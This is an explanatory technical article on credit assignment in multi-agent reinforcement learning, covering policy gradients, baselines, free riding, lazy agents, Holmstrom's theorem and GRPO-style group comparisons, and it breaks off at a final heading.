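# How credit assignment choices decide whether multi-agent training rewards free riding

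## Policy gradients, baselines and the two kinds of free riding

Reinforcement learning trains a system (the *agent*) by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number (the *reward*), and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more common. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one task and learn at the same time, and often the trainer can score only what they produce together, such as a match, a program or the answer to a question. *Credit assignment* is deciding how much of that joint result each agent, or each action, is responsible for. Some ways of assigning credit lead to agents that share the work, and others lead to agents that free ride by leaving the work to their teammates.

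Teams of language models now train in this way, sometimes with hardly any credit assignment. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine agents, made up of a chief executive and the specialists it hires, all running on one model with 120 billion parameters. Every token that any member writes gets the same credit, computed from the organisation's total reward, with no estimate of anyone's contribution. The average score over 16 benchmarks still rose from 46.3% to 51.8% in 200 training steps. The method in *s³* (2026) likewise assigns the team's result to every message, move and stretch of private reasoning. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2.5 froze the subordinate agents and trained only the one that delegates, citing ambiguous credit and unstable training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts 56 core methods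 of credit assignment for language models up to July 2026, of which only four are for teams.

### An example with two agents

Two agents face a task. Each either works or idles, without seeing the other's choice. The team succeeds with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.7 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, and each agent receives the whole of it. (A single score for the joint result, given in full to every member, is a *team reward*.) On average the agents earn this, with agent 1's payoff first:

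| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 idles |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 works** | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| **Agent 1 idles** | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1 |

We call this the costless game. An agent always gains by working: 0.2 if its partner also works and 0.6 if its partner idles. The gain is smaller beside a working partner because one competent agent can nearly do the job alone, and a smaller gain is harder to distinguish from chance.

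### How a policy gradient works

An agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action it could take. In the example, the policy is the probability $p$ of working, while a language model's policy gives a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on adjustable parameters, written $\theta$, and training changes $\theta$ to increase the expected reward. For the example, let $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so that raising $\theta$ raises $p$.

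If $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ and $r(a)$ its reward, the expected reward is $\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $\sum_a r(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)$. This is awkward to use directly, because the sum runs over every action the agent might have taken and the trainer only sees the ones it did take. An identity from calculus, $\nabla\pi(a) = \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$, gets round the difficulty. It turns the slope into an average over actions that the agent actually samples:

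$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\,\big].$$

The trainer can run the task, find the direction in parameter space that would make the sampled action more probable, multiply it by the reward, and step by the result. Averaged over many *rollouts*, or complete attempts at the task, these steps follow the true slope of the expected reward, called the *policy gradient*. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, 2018) shows that, for tasks with many steps, the trainer doesn't need to know how the environment works, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$ and drop out of the gradient.

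Now add teammates. If the agents choose independently, the probability of their joint action is the product of their separate probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to agent 1's parameters removes every term except agent 1's own. Its update is therefore

$$G\,\nabla\log\pi_1(a_1),$$

where $G$ is the team reward. The teammates appear nowhere except inside $G$. That sounds like good news, and in one respect it is, since the average update still points towards a better team. But $G$ now goes up and down for reasons that have nothing to do with agent 1.

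Suppose both agents in the example work half the time. Agent 1's rollouts then succeed with probability 0.8 when it works and 0.4 when it idles. The factor $\nabla\log\pi$ is $1-p = 0.5$ for working and $-p = -0.5$ for idling, so agent 1's update is $+0.5$ with probability 0.4 (it worked and the team succeeded), $-0.5$ with probability 0.2 (it idled and the team succeeded) and zero after any failure. The mean update is $+0.1$, towards working. The variance is 0.14, so the standard deviation is nearly four times the mean, and a third of the nonzero updates move agent 1 towards idling.

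### Subtracting a baseline

Most of that scatter is avoidable. A *baseline* is a value the trainer subtracts from the reward before the update, so that results count as better or worse than expected. Reward minus baseline is the *advantage*. The usual baseline is an average reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) identifies the baseline in GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, as the average reward over a group of rollouts of the same task.

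In the example, the average reward is 0.6. With that as the baseline, the update is $+0.2$ for working and succeeding, $-0.3$ for working and failing, $-0.2$ for idling and succeeding, and $+0.3$ for idling and failing. The mean is still $+0.1$, but the variance drops from 0.14 to 0.05, largely because failures now produce nonzero updates too.

The mean stays put for a general reason. Let $b$ be any baseline that is independent of the action $a$ that the agent samples, given the situation it is in. What the baseline contributes to the average update is

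$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big] = \mathbb{E}[b]\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = \mathbb{E}[b]\sum_a \nabla\pi(a) = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The first step uses independence, the second uses the earlier identity, and the third holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for every $\theta$. Subtracting $b$ therefore doesn't change the expected update, however poor an estimate $b$ is.

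As Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, the proof still holds if the baseline depends on the teammates' actions, as long as it does not depend on the agent's own action. Counterfactual baselines depend on teammates' actions in this way. If agent 1's baseline is 0.8 when agent 2 worked and 0.4 when it idled, the variance falls a little further, to 0.04, and the mean is still $+0.1$.

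Teammates that act later need different treatment, because the agent's action can affect what they do. For this reason, the corresponding lemma in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) allows a baseline to depend on the past but not on later states. If a planner writes instructions that a solver follows, a baseline for the planner that used the solver's answer would generally subtract some of the planner's own effect.

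In the example, the condition fails outright if the trainer compares each rollout only with others in which agent 1 made the same choice. The baseline is then 0.8 when agent 1 worked and 0.4 when it idled. Each baseline equals the average reward for that choice, so the average advantage is zero for both working and idling. The expected update is therefore also zero, and agent 1 gets no systematic push towards work, however many rollouts the trainer uses.

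### What noise can still do

Changing only the noise can still do harm. The proof covers one update at a time, but training is a long chain of updates, and each one changes which actions the agent samples next.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a problem with two actions, whose fixed rewards were 1 and 0, and set the baseline at $-1$. Both actions then have a positive advantage, so each time the agent takes an action, it becomes more likely to take that action again. Over 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the worse action. They also compared pairs of baselines with the same expected update and the same variance, one above the variance-minimizing value and the other equally far below it. On a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, all fifteen runs with the higher baseline found the best action, while some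 with the lower baseline settled on the action with reward 0.7.

So "variance" is, strictly, too narrow a word for this noise. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also supports this with a proof that in the setting it studies, the variance is unbounded with or without the usual baseline, and the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. "Noise" should mean everything about an update's distribution except its mean.

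These results concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes very large steps after rare actions. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient does converge in the two-action problem, but it can be very slow. In the costless game, an agent that works 1% of the time beside a partner that always works has an expected update of about 0.002, compared with 0.05 for an agent that works 50% of the time.

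Teammates add to the noise. Kuba and colleagues compare an update that uses the value of the whole team's joint action with one that uses a value averaged over what the teammates might have done. The extra variance for each agent is at most

$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $\epsilon$ the largest difference that one agent's action can make relative to its average, $B$ the largest size of $\nabla\log\pi$, and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. This is a ceiling, so it does not show that the noise must grow in proportion to the team. Measurements on language models suggest that it does grow, and quickly. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared plain team reward with a signal that subtracts an estimate of what the team would have scored without the agent.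 Before training, the noise of that signal was 0.41 of team reward's with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine.

They then trained teams of nine on school mathematics problems. A router picked one of the nine answers at random, and only that answer earned a reward. Because the router ignored the answers' content, the signals had the same expected update and differed only in noise. Identical copies of an agent in the same team learned from different signals. The copy with the less noisy signal beat the copy with team reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, four of the ten copies on team reward collapsed, meaning they ended more than five percentage points below their untrained accuracy, and none of the ten on the less noisy signal did. At half that learning rate none collapsed, and in teams of three the choice of signal made no detectable difference. The collapsed copies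 had become worse at mathematics, which is not quite the same as idling, but they show clearly that an update can be right on average and still ruin an agent.

### Free riding by incentive, and the lazy agent

Nothing so far gives an agent a reason to idle. Now let work cost the worker 0.3, and leave everything else as it was. This is the costly game:

| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 idles |
|---|---|---|
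| **Agent 1 works** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.7 |
| **Agent 1 idles** | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 |

An agent whose partner works now gets 0.7 by idling and 0.6 by working. The pair still does best when both work (1.2 in total, against 1.1 with one worker and 0.2 with none). This is a *social dilemma*, in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. It is milder than the prisoner's dilemma, in which the selfish choice is better whatever the partner does. Here, an agent whose partner idles gets more by working (0.4) than by idling (0.1).

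Before subtracting the penalty for working, a second worker raises each agent's reward by 0.2 and the pair's total by 0.4. If the penalty were less than 0.2, both agents would choose to work. The pair would be better off with one agent idle if it were more than 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the second agent's work raises the pair's total reward but lowers its own, so it does better by not working. This is *free riding by incentive*, in which an agent contributes little because its own reward is higher that way. In training, the penalty could be a deduction for every token an agent writes or for failed tool calls, if it applied to that agent alone.

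The policy gradient registers the change at once. If agent 1 works with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, agent 1's expected update is

$$p(1-p)(0.6-0.4q)\ \text{ in the costless game,}\qquad p(1-p)(0.3-0.4q)\ \text{ in the costly game.}$$

The costless expression is always positive. The costly one is negative when the partner works more than three quarters of the time, and training then pushes agent 1 towards idling. Training is working correctly in this case, and no admissible baseline will change the sign, so reducing the noise would only make the agent learn to idle more reliably.

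A *lazy agent* also contributes little, but its reward would rise if it contributed, and training fails to correct it. An agent stuck idling in the costless game is lazy in this sense. The term goes back at least to *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), in which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues found that a single learner controlling two players often ended up with one active and the other idle. They give the example of a two-player football team with goals as the team reward. One player becomes the better scorer, and the other learns to stop shooting because its shots turn out worse on average. This is a somewhat borderline case, because the team is better off at that moment if the weaker player holds back, even though that player then misses out on practice.

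Language models do it too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs in which one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning agent often copied or summarised its partner's text, or returned a blank, and the pair scored slightly lower on a mathematics benchmark than it had before training. Nobody was paying it to be idle. (They trace much of the trouble to a normalising term in the training objective, so noise is not the only route to laziness.)

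The literature does not always distinguish these two failures. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) uses *free-riding* to mean silent sub-agents receiving equal credit under a shared reward. In an example from *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), team reward gives a member that made only wrong claims as much as the members that found the answer. Equal reward is unfair within a single rollout, but it does not give an agent an incentive to idle. In the costless game, an idler beside a worker collects the same 0.7 as the worker, but it would collect 0.9 if it worked. A policy gradient depends on how an agent's reward varies with its own actions, not on how that reward compares with a teammate's.

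The two failures look alike, since in both one agent works and the other does not, but they need different fixes. A lazy agent needs a better learning signal, while an agent that free rides because its incentives favor it already has a good signal and needs a different reward.

### Exploitation and reciprocity

Two more terms describe how agents treat each other, and both apply only in the costly game. *Exploitation* is gaining at the expense of a partner that keeps cooperating. If agent 2 works no matter what, agent 1 can idle and get 0.7 while agent 2 gets 0.4. Ordinary training can produce this outcome without anyone intending it. The agents are in equilibrium when both work three quarters of the time, but this equilibrium is unstable when each agent has its own parameters. If one agent works slightly less, the other gains more from working and so works more, which makes idling more attractive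 to the first. This continues until one agent always works and the other never does.

*Reciprocity* is cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not. It requires repeated rounds and some memory of them. Suppose agent 2 works in the first round and then copies whatever agent 1 did in the round before. If agent 1 idles once, it earns 0.7, but if it goes back to work in the next round, it works alone and earns 0.4. Its total over the two rounds is 1.1, compared with 1.2 for working in both. Free riding against such a partner lowers agent 1's total reward, at least until the last round. However, withdrawing cooperation also lowers the immediate reward of the agent that withdraws, because beside an idle partner it earns 0.1 by idling and 0.4 by working. A learner whose update uses only the current round's reward will therefore learn to stop withdrawing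 cooperation.

### The question to ask of a credit scheme

A credit assignment scheme can change the expected update or only the noise. The 0.3 cost changes the expected update, and with it what the agent is rewarded for, while the 0.6 baseline changes only the noise. Some schemes are harder to classify. One is winner-take-all, in which a router chooses one agent's answer and only that agent gets the reward. Ben-Gal and Tong give a case with two agents that both have the right answer, where the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8. The team would have done just as well without agent 1, yet agent 1 earns 0.8 on average. They prove that under this rule each agent follows the gradient of its own expected reward from being chosen, and that this differs from the team's interest because of the reward the agent takes from its competitors. When the router ignores the answers, as in their nine-agent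 test, the same rule has the correct expected update. Whether a rule changes the expected update can therefore depend on the system around it as well as on the rule itself.

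## Choosing whose reward each agent maximises

Before the trainer can subtract a baseline, there has to be a reward to subtract it from, and someone has to decide whose payoff that reward measures. In the costly game, where work costs the worker 0.3, four natural choices lead to three different outcomes:

| Each agent's reward | Gain from working beside a worker | Gain from working beside an idler | Where training leads |
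|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (1 for success, minus own cost) | −0.1 | +0.3 | One works |
| Equal split (0.5 for success, minus own cost) | −0.2 | 0 | Neither works |
| Full team reward (1 for success, cost ignored) | +0.2 | +0.6 | Both work |
| Sum of both payoffs | +0.1 | +0.9 | Both work |

When each agent maximises its own payoff, the social dilemma remains. Training settles with one worker and one free rider, and the pair earns 1.1 instead of 1.2. Each agent already gets the full success reward here, so the incentive to free ride comes from the penalty for working, which falls only on the worker.

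Splitting the reward equally is worse. Suppose a success earns a total reward of 1 and each of two agents gets half. Working while the other idles then raises an agent's expected reward by 0.3, which only just makes up for the effort, and working while the other works raises it by 0.1. Both agents drift towards idling, and the team ends up succeeding one time in ten. Larger teams dilute the reward further, since an idler in a team of $n$ saves all of its own effort but bears only $1/n$ of the team's lost reward.

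Giving each agent the full success reward and ignoring the cost makes the game costless again, so both agents work. That is fine if the trainer doesn't mind the cost. If the cost is real and above 0.4, both agents would still work even though the pair would do better with one idle.

Summing the payoffs avoids the overshoot. At a cost of 0.3, agent 1's expected update is $p(1-p)(0.9-0.8q)$, which is positive however often the partner works. Averaging the two payoffs would work just as well, since halving a reward only halves the step size. Unlike the equal split, which leaves each agent with the full cost of its own work, the average divides the costs as well as the success.

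### Holmstrom's theorem

Economists have studied this problem in teams of people. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) considers members whose effort is unobserved, so their pay can depend only on what the team produces. Each of $n>1$ members chooses an effort $a_i$ at a private cost $v_i(a_i)$, and together they produce $x(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. Efficient effort maximises output minus everyone's costs. A sharing rule pays member $i$ the amount $s_i(x)$, and the payments must add up to exactly $x$ for every possible $x$. If efficiency requires positive effort from every member, no such rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof of this theorem.

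For smooth sharing rules the proof takes three lines. Efficiency requires that each member's last unit of effort cost what it produces. A member who looks after their own pay compares that cost with their own share of the product:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i) \quad\text{(efficient)}, \qquad s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i) \quad\text{(in the member's interest)}.$$

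Both can hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$ for every member, so that each member's pay rises one for one with output. This is impossible with more than one member, because the slopes would then add up to $n$, but they must add up to 1 since the payments add up to $x$.

As Border points out, this leaves open rules that jump, such as a bonus for hitting a target. For the general argument, suppose output falls short by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Any member could have caused that by easing off, saving about $\varepsilon$ in effort. Nobody can tell who did it, so everyone's pay has to fall by about $\varepsilon$ to deter them all. Total pay for the $n$ members must then fall by about $n\varepsilon$, but the team has only $\varepsilon$ less to pay out.

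The costly game has two actions and some luck instead of a continuous choice of effort, but the arithmetic is similar. Idling beside a worker saves an agent 0.3 and lowers the chance of success by 0.2, so work is worthwhile only if the agent's reward is at least 1.5 higher after a success than after a failure. Two agents therefore need a combined 3, but a success is worth only 2 to the pair. Neither uneven shares nor fining one agent to pay the other can make work worthwhile for both.

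Dropping the requirement that the payments add up solves the problem. Both agents would work if each lost a little more than 0.5 after every failure and nobody collected the fine. Holmstrom saw this as a role for an owner outside the team, who can run such a scheme. Rasmusen (1987) found another exception, which applies when team members are risk-averse, but it is little use to a trainer whose agents maximise expected reward. The theorem also assumes that nobody can measure individual contributions, so it doesn't cover payments based on them, such as the Shapley value.

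### Why training escapes the theorem

A trainer is in the owner's position, but has a further advantage. Unlike money, a reward is a number in an update rule, so giving it to one agent takes nothing from another. When both agents work and succeed, their payoffs add up to 1.4, and the trainer can give 1.4 to each of them.

A more basic reason is that the team members in Holmstrom's model bear the cost of their own effort under any contract, while an agent in training has no cost of effort except the one the trainer puts in its reward. The trainer can just as easily divide that cost among all the agents' rewards. This is why rewarding each agent with the average payoff gets both to work, even though their rewards add up to the total payoff.

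The theorem applies again once agents weigh their own costs against a share of the result. Some language models do this without any training on such rewards. In a text game, Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, let models either keep a local reward of 0.35 or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a hazard in a partner's task. Team success was worth 1, and Malenfant varied the share that went to the model. Helping raised the model's own payoff only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee. Across nine fees, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to helping at a share within 0.03 of this break-even point on average. Fable 5, however, helped in 98% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, although it ranked the payoffs correctly when asked. Private shares therefore influence some models, but a model's existing dispositions can outweigh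 them.

### What the summed reward leaves unsolved

Summed payoffs give every agent a reason to work, but they don't isolate the effect of that agent's work. When its partner always works, an agent that works raises the sum by 0.1 on average, while success rather than failure raises it by 2. The agent would need about 480 rollouts of each action before the 0.1 difference reached two standard errors. If each agent maximises its own payoff instead, the difference is also 0.1 but favours idling, and detecting it takes about 120 rollouts of each action, a quarter as many.

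Experiments with a game called Clean Up suggest that this matters in practice. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean, which earns nothing. The game is a *sequential social dilemma*, a social dilemma that unfolds over many steps, so cooperating takes a pattern of behaviour rather than a single action. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents on the game, with ten runs for each kind of reward. When each agent maximised its own reward, all ten runs ended with one cleaner and one agent that only harvested. The same happened in all ten runs when each agent maximised the average of the two agents' rewards.

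The causes must differ, though. When trained on its own reward, the harvester free rides because it has an incentive to. When trained on the averaged reward, it gains nothing at its partner's expense, and both agents could have done better. The pair earned 0.18 per step, while another reward scheme reached 0.31 in the same game with about the same amount of cleaning, shared between the two. The harvester may be a lazy agent, or it may be stuck if the better arrangement requires both agents to change at once. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

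Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, saw something similar with seven agents. On summed rewards the group collected about 40 apples per episode. Two agents did the harvesting, and the rest cleaned or did nothing. When the reward was instead the sum of the *logarithms* of the agents' expected payoffs, which favours even outcomes, the group collected about 120. Agents rewarded for the total got a third as much of it as agents rewarded for something else, so the shortfall can't be a matter of incentives. (The runs were short, at 300,000 steps, and the summed reward might have caught up with more training.)

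### Partial altruism and reshaped rewards

If sharing the full reward makes credit hard to assign, the trainer can instead give each agent its own payoff plus a fraction $w$ of its partner's. In the costly game, an agent that idles while its partner works raises its own payoff by 0.1 and lowers its partner's by 0.2, so both agents work once $w$ exceeds 0.5.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tried five values of this fraction in nine dilemmas. Four of them show how much the best value varies:

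| Average return | $w=0$ (own reward) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1260 | 1780 | 1310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, where agents earn more by mining gold together than by mining iron by themselves, quarter sharing is enough. In Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value when agents give them away, anything short of full sharing greatly reduces the return. Clean Up is the exception, since half sharing returns nearly twice as much as full sharing. Guo and colleagues suggest that some individual reward helps agents learn which of their actions led to reward. The results at 0.5 and 0.75 vary widely between runs, so the exact peak is uncertain.

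Xu and colleagues derive the required fraction for two-player dilemmas with logarithmic payoffs. If $R$ is the payoff when both cooperate, $T$ the payoff for defecting on a cooperator and $S$ what that cooperator gets, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when

$$w \ge \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}.$$

For the costly game ($T=0.7$, $R=0.6$, $S=0.4$), this gives 0.38 instead of 0.5, because logarithms give more weight to a loss to the worse-off agent. In their Clean Up runs with the more stable of two algorithms, a fraction of 0.7 did best, while full altruism gave the lowest total and the least equal shares.

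Wei and colleagues combined altruism with a preference for equal returns. This was the scheme that reached 0.31, and nine of its ten runs ended with two cleaners. In an easier version of the game, where the cleaning tool never failed, only six runs did. Stronger altruism increased the total amount of cleaning, while a stronger preference for equality spread the cleaning more evenly without changing the total much. They tuned both settings on the same game, so the result probably overstates how well the scheme works.

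Rewarding equality by itself is riskier. *Inequity aversion* subtracts $\beta$ from an agent's reward for every unit it is ahead of the others and $\alpha$ for every unit it is behind. In the costly game, a free rider is 0.3 ahead, so it prefers to work if $\beta$ is above one third. But the lone worker is 0.3 behind, so if $\alpha$ is above 1, it prefers to stop working, which leaves both agents with 0.1.

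Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, found similar behaviour when agents' rewards were unequal from the start. Ten agents harvested apples, worth 1.5 each to five of them and 0.5 each to the rest. Under inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving. Under another reward that favoured equal earnings, the low earners targeted the high earners with a beam that puts an agent out of play for 25 steps, because this narrowed the earnings gap. Both problems eased when Demir and colleagues measured each agent's recent earnings against its own best and worst so far before comparing agents.

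A trainer can also let agents affect each other's rewards. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The agents also learned to rate their neighbours, and a poor rating scaled down the rated agent's payoff. In the harder of two versions, 98% of choices were cooperative. When agents could see the ratings but their payoffs stayed as they were, none were. In the milder version, seeing the ratings was enough for 95%. Better information can do a lot when the temptation is small, but in the harder dilemma only a change in the reward worked. (In the costly game, scaling the free rider's 0.7 by anything below six sevenths would be enough.)

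### Altruists among selfish partners

One objection to training agents on summed payoffs is that others can exploit them. Such an agent learns to work regardless of what its partner does, so a partner trained on its own payoff can free ride.

Guo and colleagues mixed altruists, trained on common reward, with selfish agents, trained on their own individual rewards. In Clean Up, once at least three altruists were keeping the river clean, a selfish agent did better than it would have by helping. In the open version of Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some unpicked. A single selfish agent badly hurt all the others there by taking the last apples, which the altruists had left so that more would grow.

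A trainer who controls every agent in the team can avoid this problem by leaving out selfish agents. The problem matters when partners come from elsewhere. The fraction $w$ is the same for a partner that works and one that never does, so the reward does not teach an altruist to treat them differently. Wei and colleagues' agents could retaliate with a beam that took 1 from their own reward and 50 from the target's, but they tended not to use it on free riders. Ratings like those of Ren and colleagues do distinguish between partners, but they work by lowering the defector's training reward, which has no effect on a partner trained by somebody else.

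## Choosing what each result is compared with

After developers choose whose payoff each reward measures, they need a baseline to compare it with. A common method for language models is to run the same task several times and compare the results. Comparing separate attempts by the whole team changes only the noise in the training signal, but comparing teammates with each other can turn a reward for working into a reward for idling.

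### GRPO step by step

Older methods train a second network to predict rewards and use its predictions as the baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without that network, which, according to Mishra and colleagues, doubles the memory and computation. For each task, the trainer:

1. samples $K$ rollouts from the current policy;
2. scores them, giving rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$;
3. subtracts the group's average from each reward;
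4. multiplies the update for every token in a rollout by that rollout's result.

The advantage of rollout $k$ is therefore

$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j .$$

This is a *group-relative estimate*. Many versions also divide it by the group's standard deviation, although a paired test in *Rufus-Air* (2026) favoured leaving that out. Full implementations limit the size of each update and penalise drift from a reference model, but the advantage determines which rollouts count as good.

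If $m$ of the $K$ rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of $1-m/K$ and each failure has an advantage of $-m/K$. In a group of four, a single success gets $+0.75$, while three successes get $+0.25$ each. The advantages always add to zero. If all rollouts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

Strictly, the group average breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the agent's own action, because it includes the rollout's own reward, but the effect is small. With $K$ rollouts, that reward makes up $1/K$ of the average, so subtracting the average cancels $1/K$ of the expected update. The other rewards come from separate attempts, which the action cannot affect. With four rollouts, the expected update is three quarters of its full size and points in the same direction.

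### Comparing whole teams

In the team version, the trainer samples $K$ attempts by the whole team, computes one advantage for each attempt, and gives it to every member. Here are four rollouts of the costless game, in which two succeed and two fail:

| Rollout | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Outcome | Advantage for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | works | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | idles | works | 1 | +0.5 |
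| 3 | works | idles | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | idles | idles | 0 | −0.5 |

In rollout 2, agent 1 idled while agent 2 did the job, and the update makes agent 1 more likely to idle. In rollout 3, agent 1 worked but the team failed, and the update makes it less likely to work. These two updates cancel the sensible ones from rollouts 1 and 4, so agent 1 learns nothing from the four rollouts. Agent 2 happened to work in both successes and idle in both failures, so all four updates make it more likely to work.

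*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains a main agent together with the sub-agents it delegates research to, treats it as a supervision error when a team's failure penalises a helpful sub-agent or its success reinforces a harmful one. These updates are errors in a single rollout, but they average out over many rollouts because sub-agents that idle end up in winning teams less often than those that work.

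Suppose both agents work half the time and the trainer uses groups of four. When agent 1 works, its advantage is positive in 63% of rollouts and negative in 19%. When it idles, its advantage is positive in 31% and negative in 56%. The remaining rollouts have zero advantage because every outcome in their group was the same. The average advantage is $+0.15$ for working and $-0.15$ for idling.

Counting how often idlers get positive credit doesn't show whether training favours idling. With a partner that always works, idling gets a positive advantage in 34% of rollouts and a negative one in 30%, so the trainer reinforces it more often than it discourages it. The average advantage is still negative, at $-0.075$, because failures are rare with a good partner and a rare failure gets a large negative advantage. If three rollouts succeed and one fails, the failure gets $-0.75$ and each success gets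 $+0.25$.

### What a competent partner does to the signal

The average favours work, but an agent may need many rollouts before that average stands out from chance. A simple measure is the number of rollouts of each action after which the gap between the two success rates equals two standard errors. If the team succeeds with probability $s_w$ when the agent works and $s_i$ when it idles, that number is

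$$n = \frac{4\,\big[s_w(1-s_w)+s_i(1-s_i)\big]}{(s_w-s_i)^2}.$$

Beside a working partner, the agent has to tell 0.9 from 0.7:

$$n = \frac{4\,(0.09+0.21)}{0.2^2} = 30.$$

Beside an idle partner, it has to tell 0.7 from 0.1:

$$n = \frac{4\,(0.21+0.09)}{0.6^2} \approx 3.3,$$

so four rollouts of each action are enough. The numerators are the same. The whole difference comes from the gap, which is a third as large beside a working partner, so the agent needs nine times as many rollouts. (More teammates usually make this worse.)

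Two standard errors is only a yardstick. An agent can learn before the evidence reaches it, because a policy gradient uses every rollout, however slight the evidence. But the calculation shows why the order of learning matters. If agent 2 learns to work first, learning becomes much harder for agent 1, even though nothing about agent 1 or its incentives has changed.

An agent that has already drifted towards idling needs even more rollouts, because it seldom tries working. With a working partner, an agent that works half the time needs 60 rollouts in total before the difference between working and idling reaches two standard errors. An agent that works 1% of the time needs about 920.

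The training signal also shrinks as the agents succeed more often. Once both agents work nearly all the time, about two thirds of groups of four contain four successes, and neither agent learns anything from those groups.

### Comparing teammates with each other

Comparing the two agents within a single rollout might cancel out any luck they shared, since both faced the same task under the same conditions. The trainer also wouldn't need to run the task several times.

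What drops out is the reason to work. Take the costly game, and let $S$ be 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the agents' costs, each 0.3 for working and 0 for idling. The payoffs are $u_1 = S-c_1$ and $u_2 = S-c_2$. If the baseline is the average of the two, agent 1's advantage is

$$A_1 = (S-c_1)-\frac{(S-c_1)+(S-c_2)}{2} = \frac{c_2-c_1}{2}.$$

The reward for success cancels out, so raising it from 1 to 100 would change nothing. Agent 1 gets $-0.15$ if it works while its partner idles, $+0.15$ if it idles while its partner works, and zero if both do the same. Idling is therefore better by 0.15 whatever the partner does, and the expected update, $-0.15\,p(1-p)$, always favours idling.

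Under this comparison both agents end up idle and earn 0.2, whereas training each agent on its own payoff with a proper baseline leaves one agent working, and the pair earns 1.1. In the costless game, every advantage is zero, so no agent learns anything.

Leaving agent 1's own payoff out of the average doesn't help. The advantage becomes $u_1-u_2 = c_2-c_1$, which is twice as large but still doesn't depend on whether the team succeeds. This is because when agent 1's work makes the team succeed, its partner's payoff also rises, which raises the baseline. A baseline from other rollouts doesn't rise in this way, because agent 1's actions in one rollout don't affect the outcome of another.

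Comparing rollouts changes how noisily the trainer measures the objective, but comparing teammates changes the objective itself, because each agent now gains by outdoing the others. This is a zero-sum contest, since the advantages add up to zero whether the team succeeds or fails. In a team of $n$, the gain from idling is $0.3(n-1)/n$, which approaches the full 0.3 penalty for working as the team grows.

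A trainer can also mix the two comparisons, perhaps without noticing, by putting every agent from every rollout into one group. With four rollouts of the costly game and each agent on its own payoff, the group contains eight rewards, one of which belongs to the partner in the same rollout. Under a proper baseline, idling becomes the better choice when the partner works more than 75% of the time. In the mixed group, that threshold falls to 62.5%. With 16 rollouts it is 72.5%, because the partner's reward is one of 32. Mixing causes this distortion only when the rewards have a private part. If all members receive an identical team reward, the average over agents equals the average over rollouts.

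### A team as one unit

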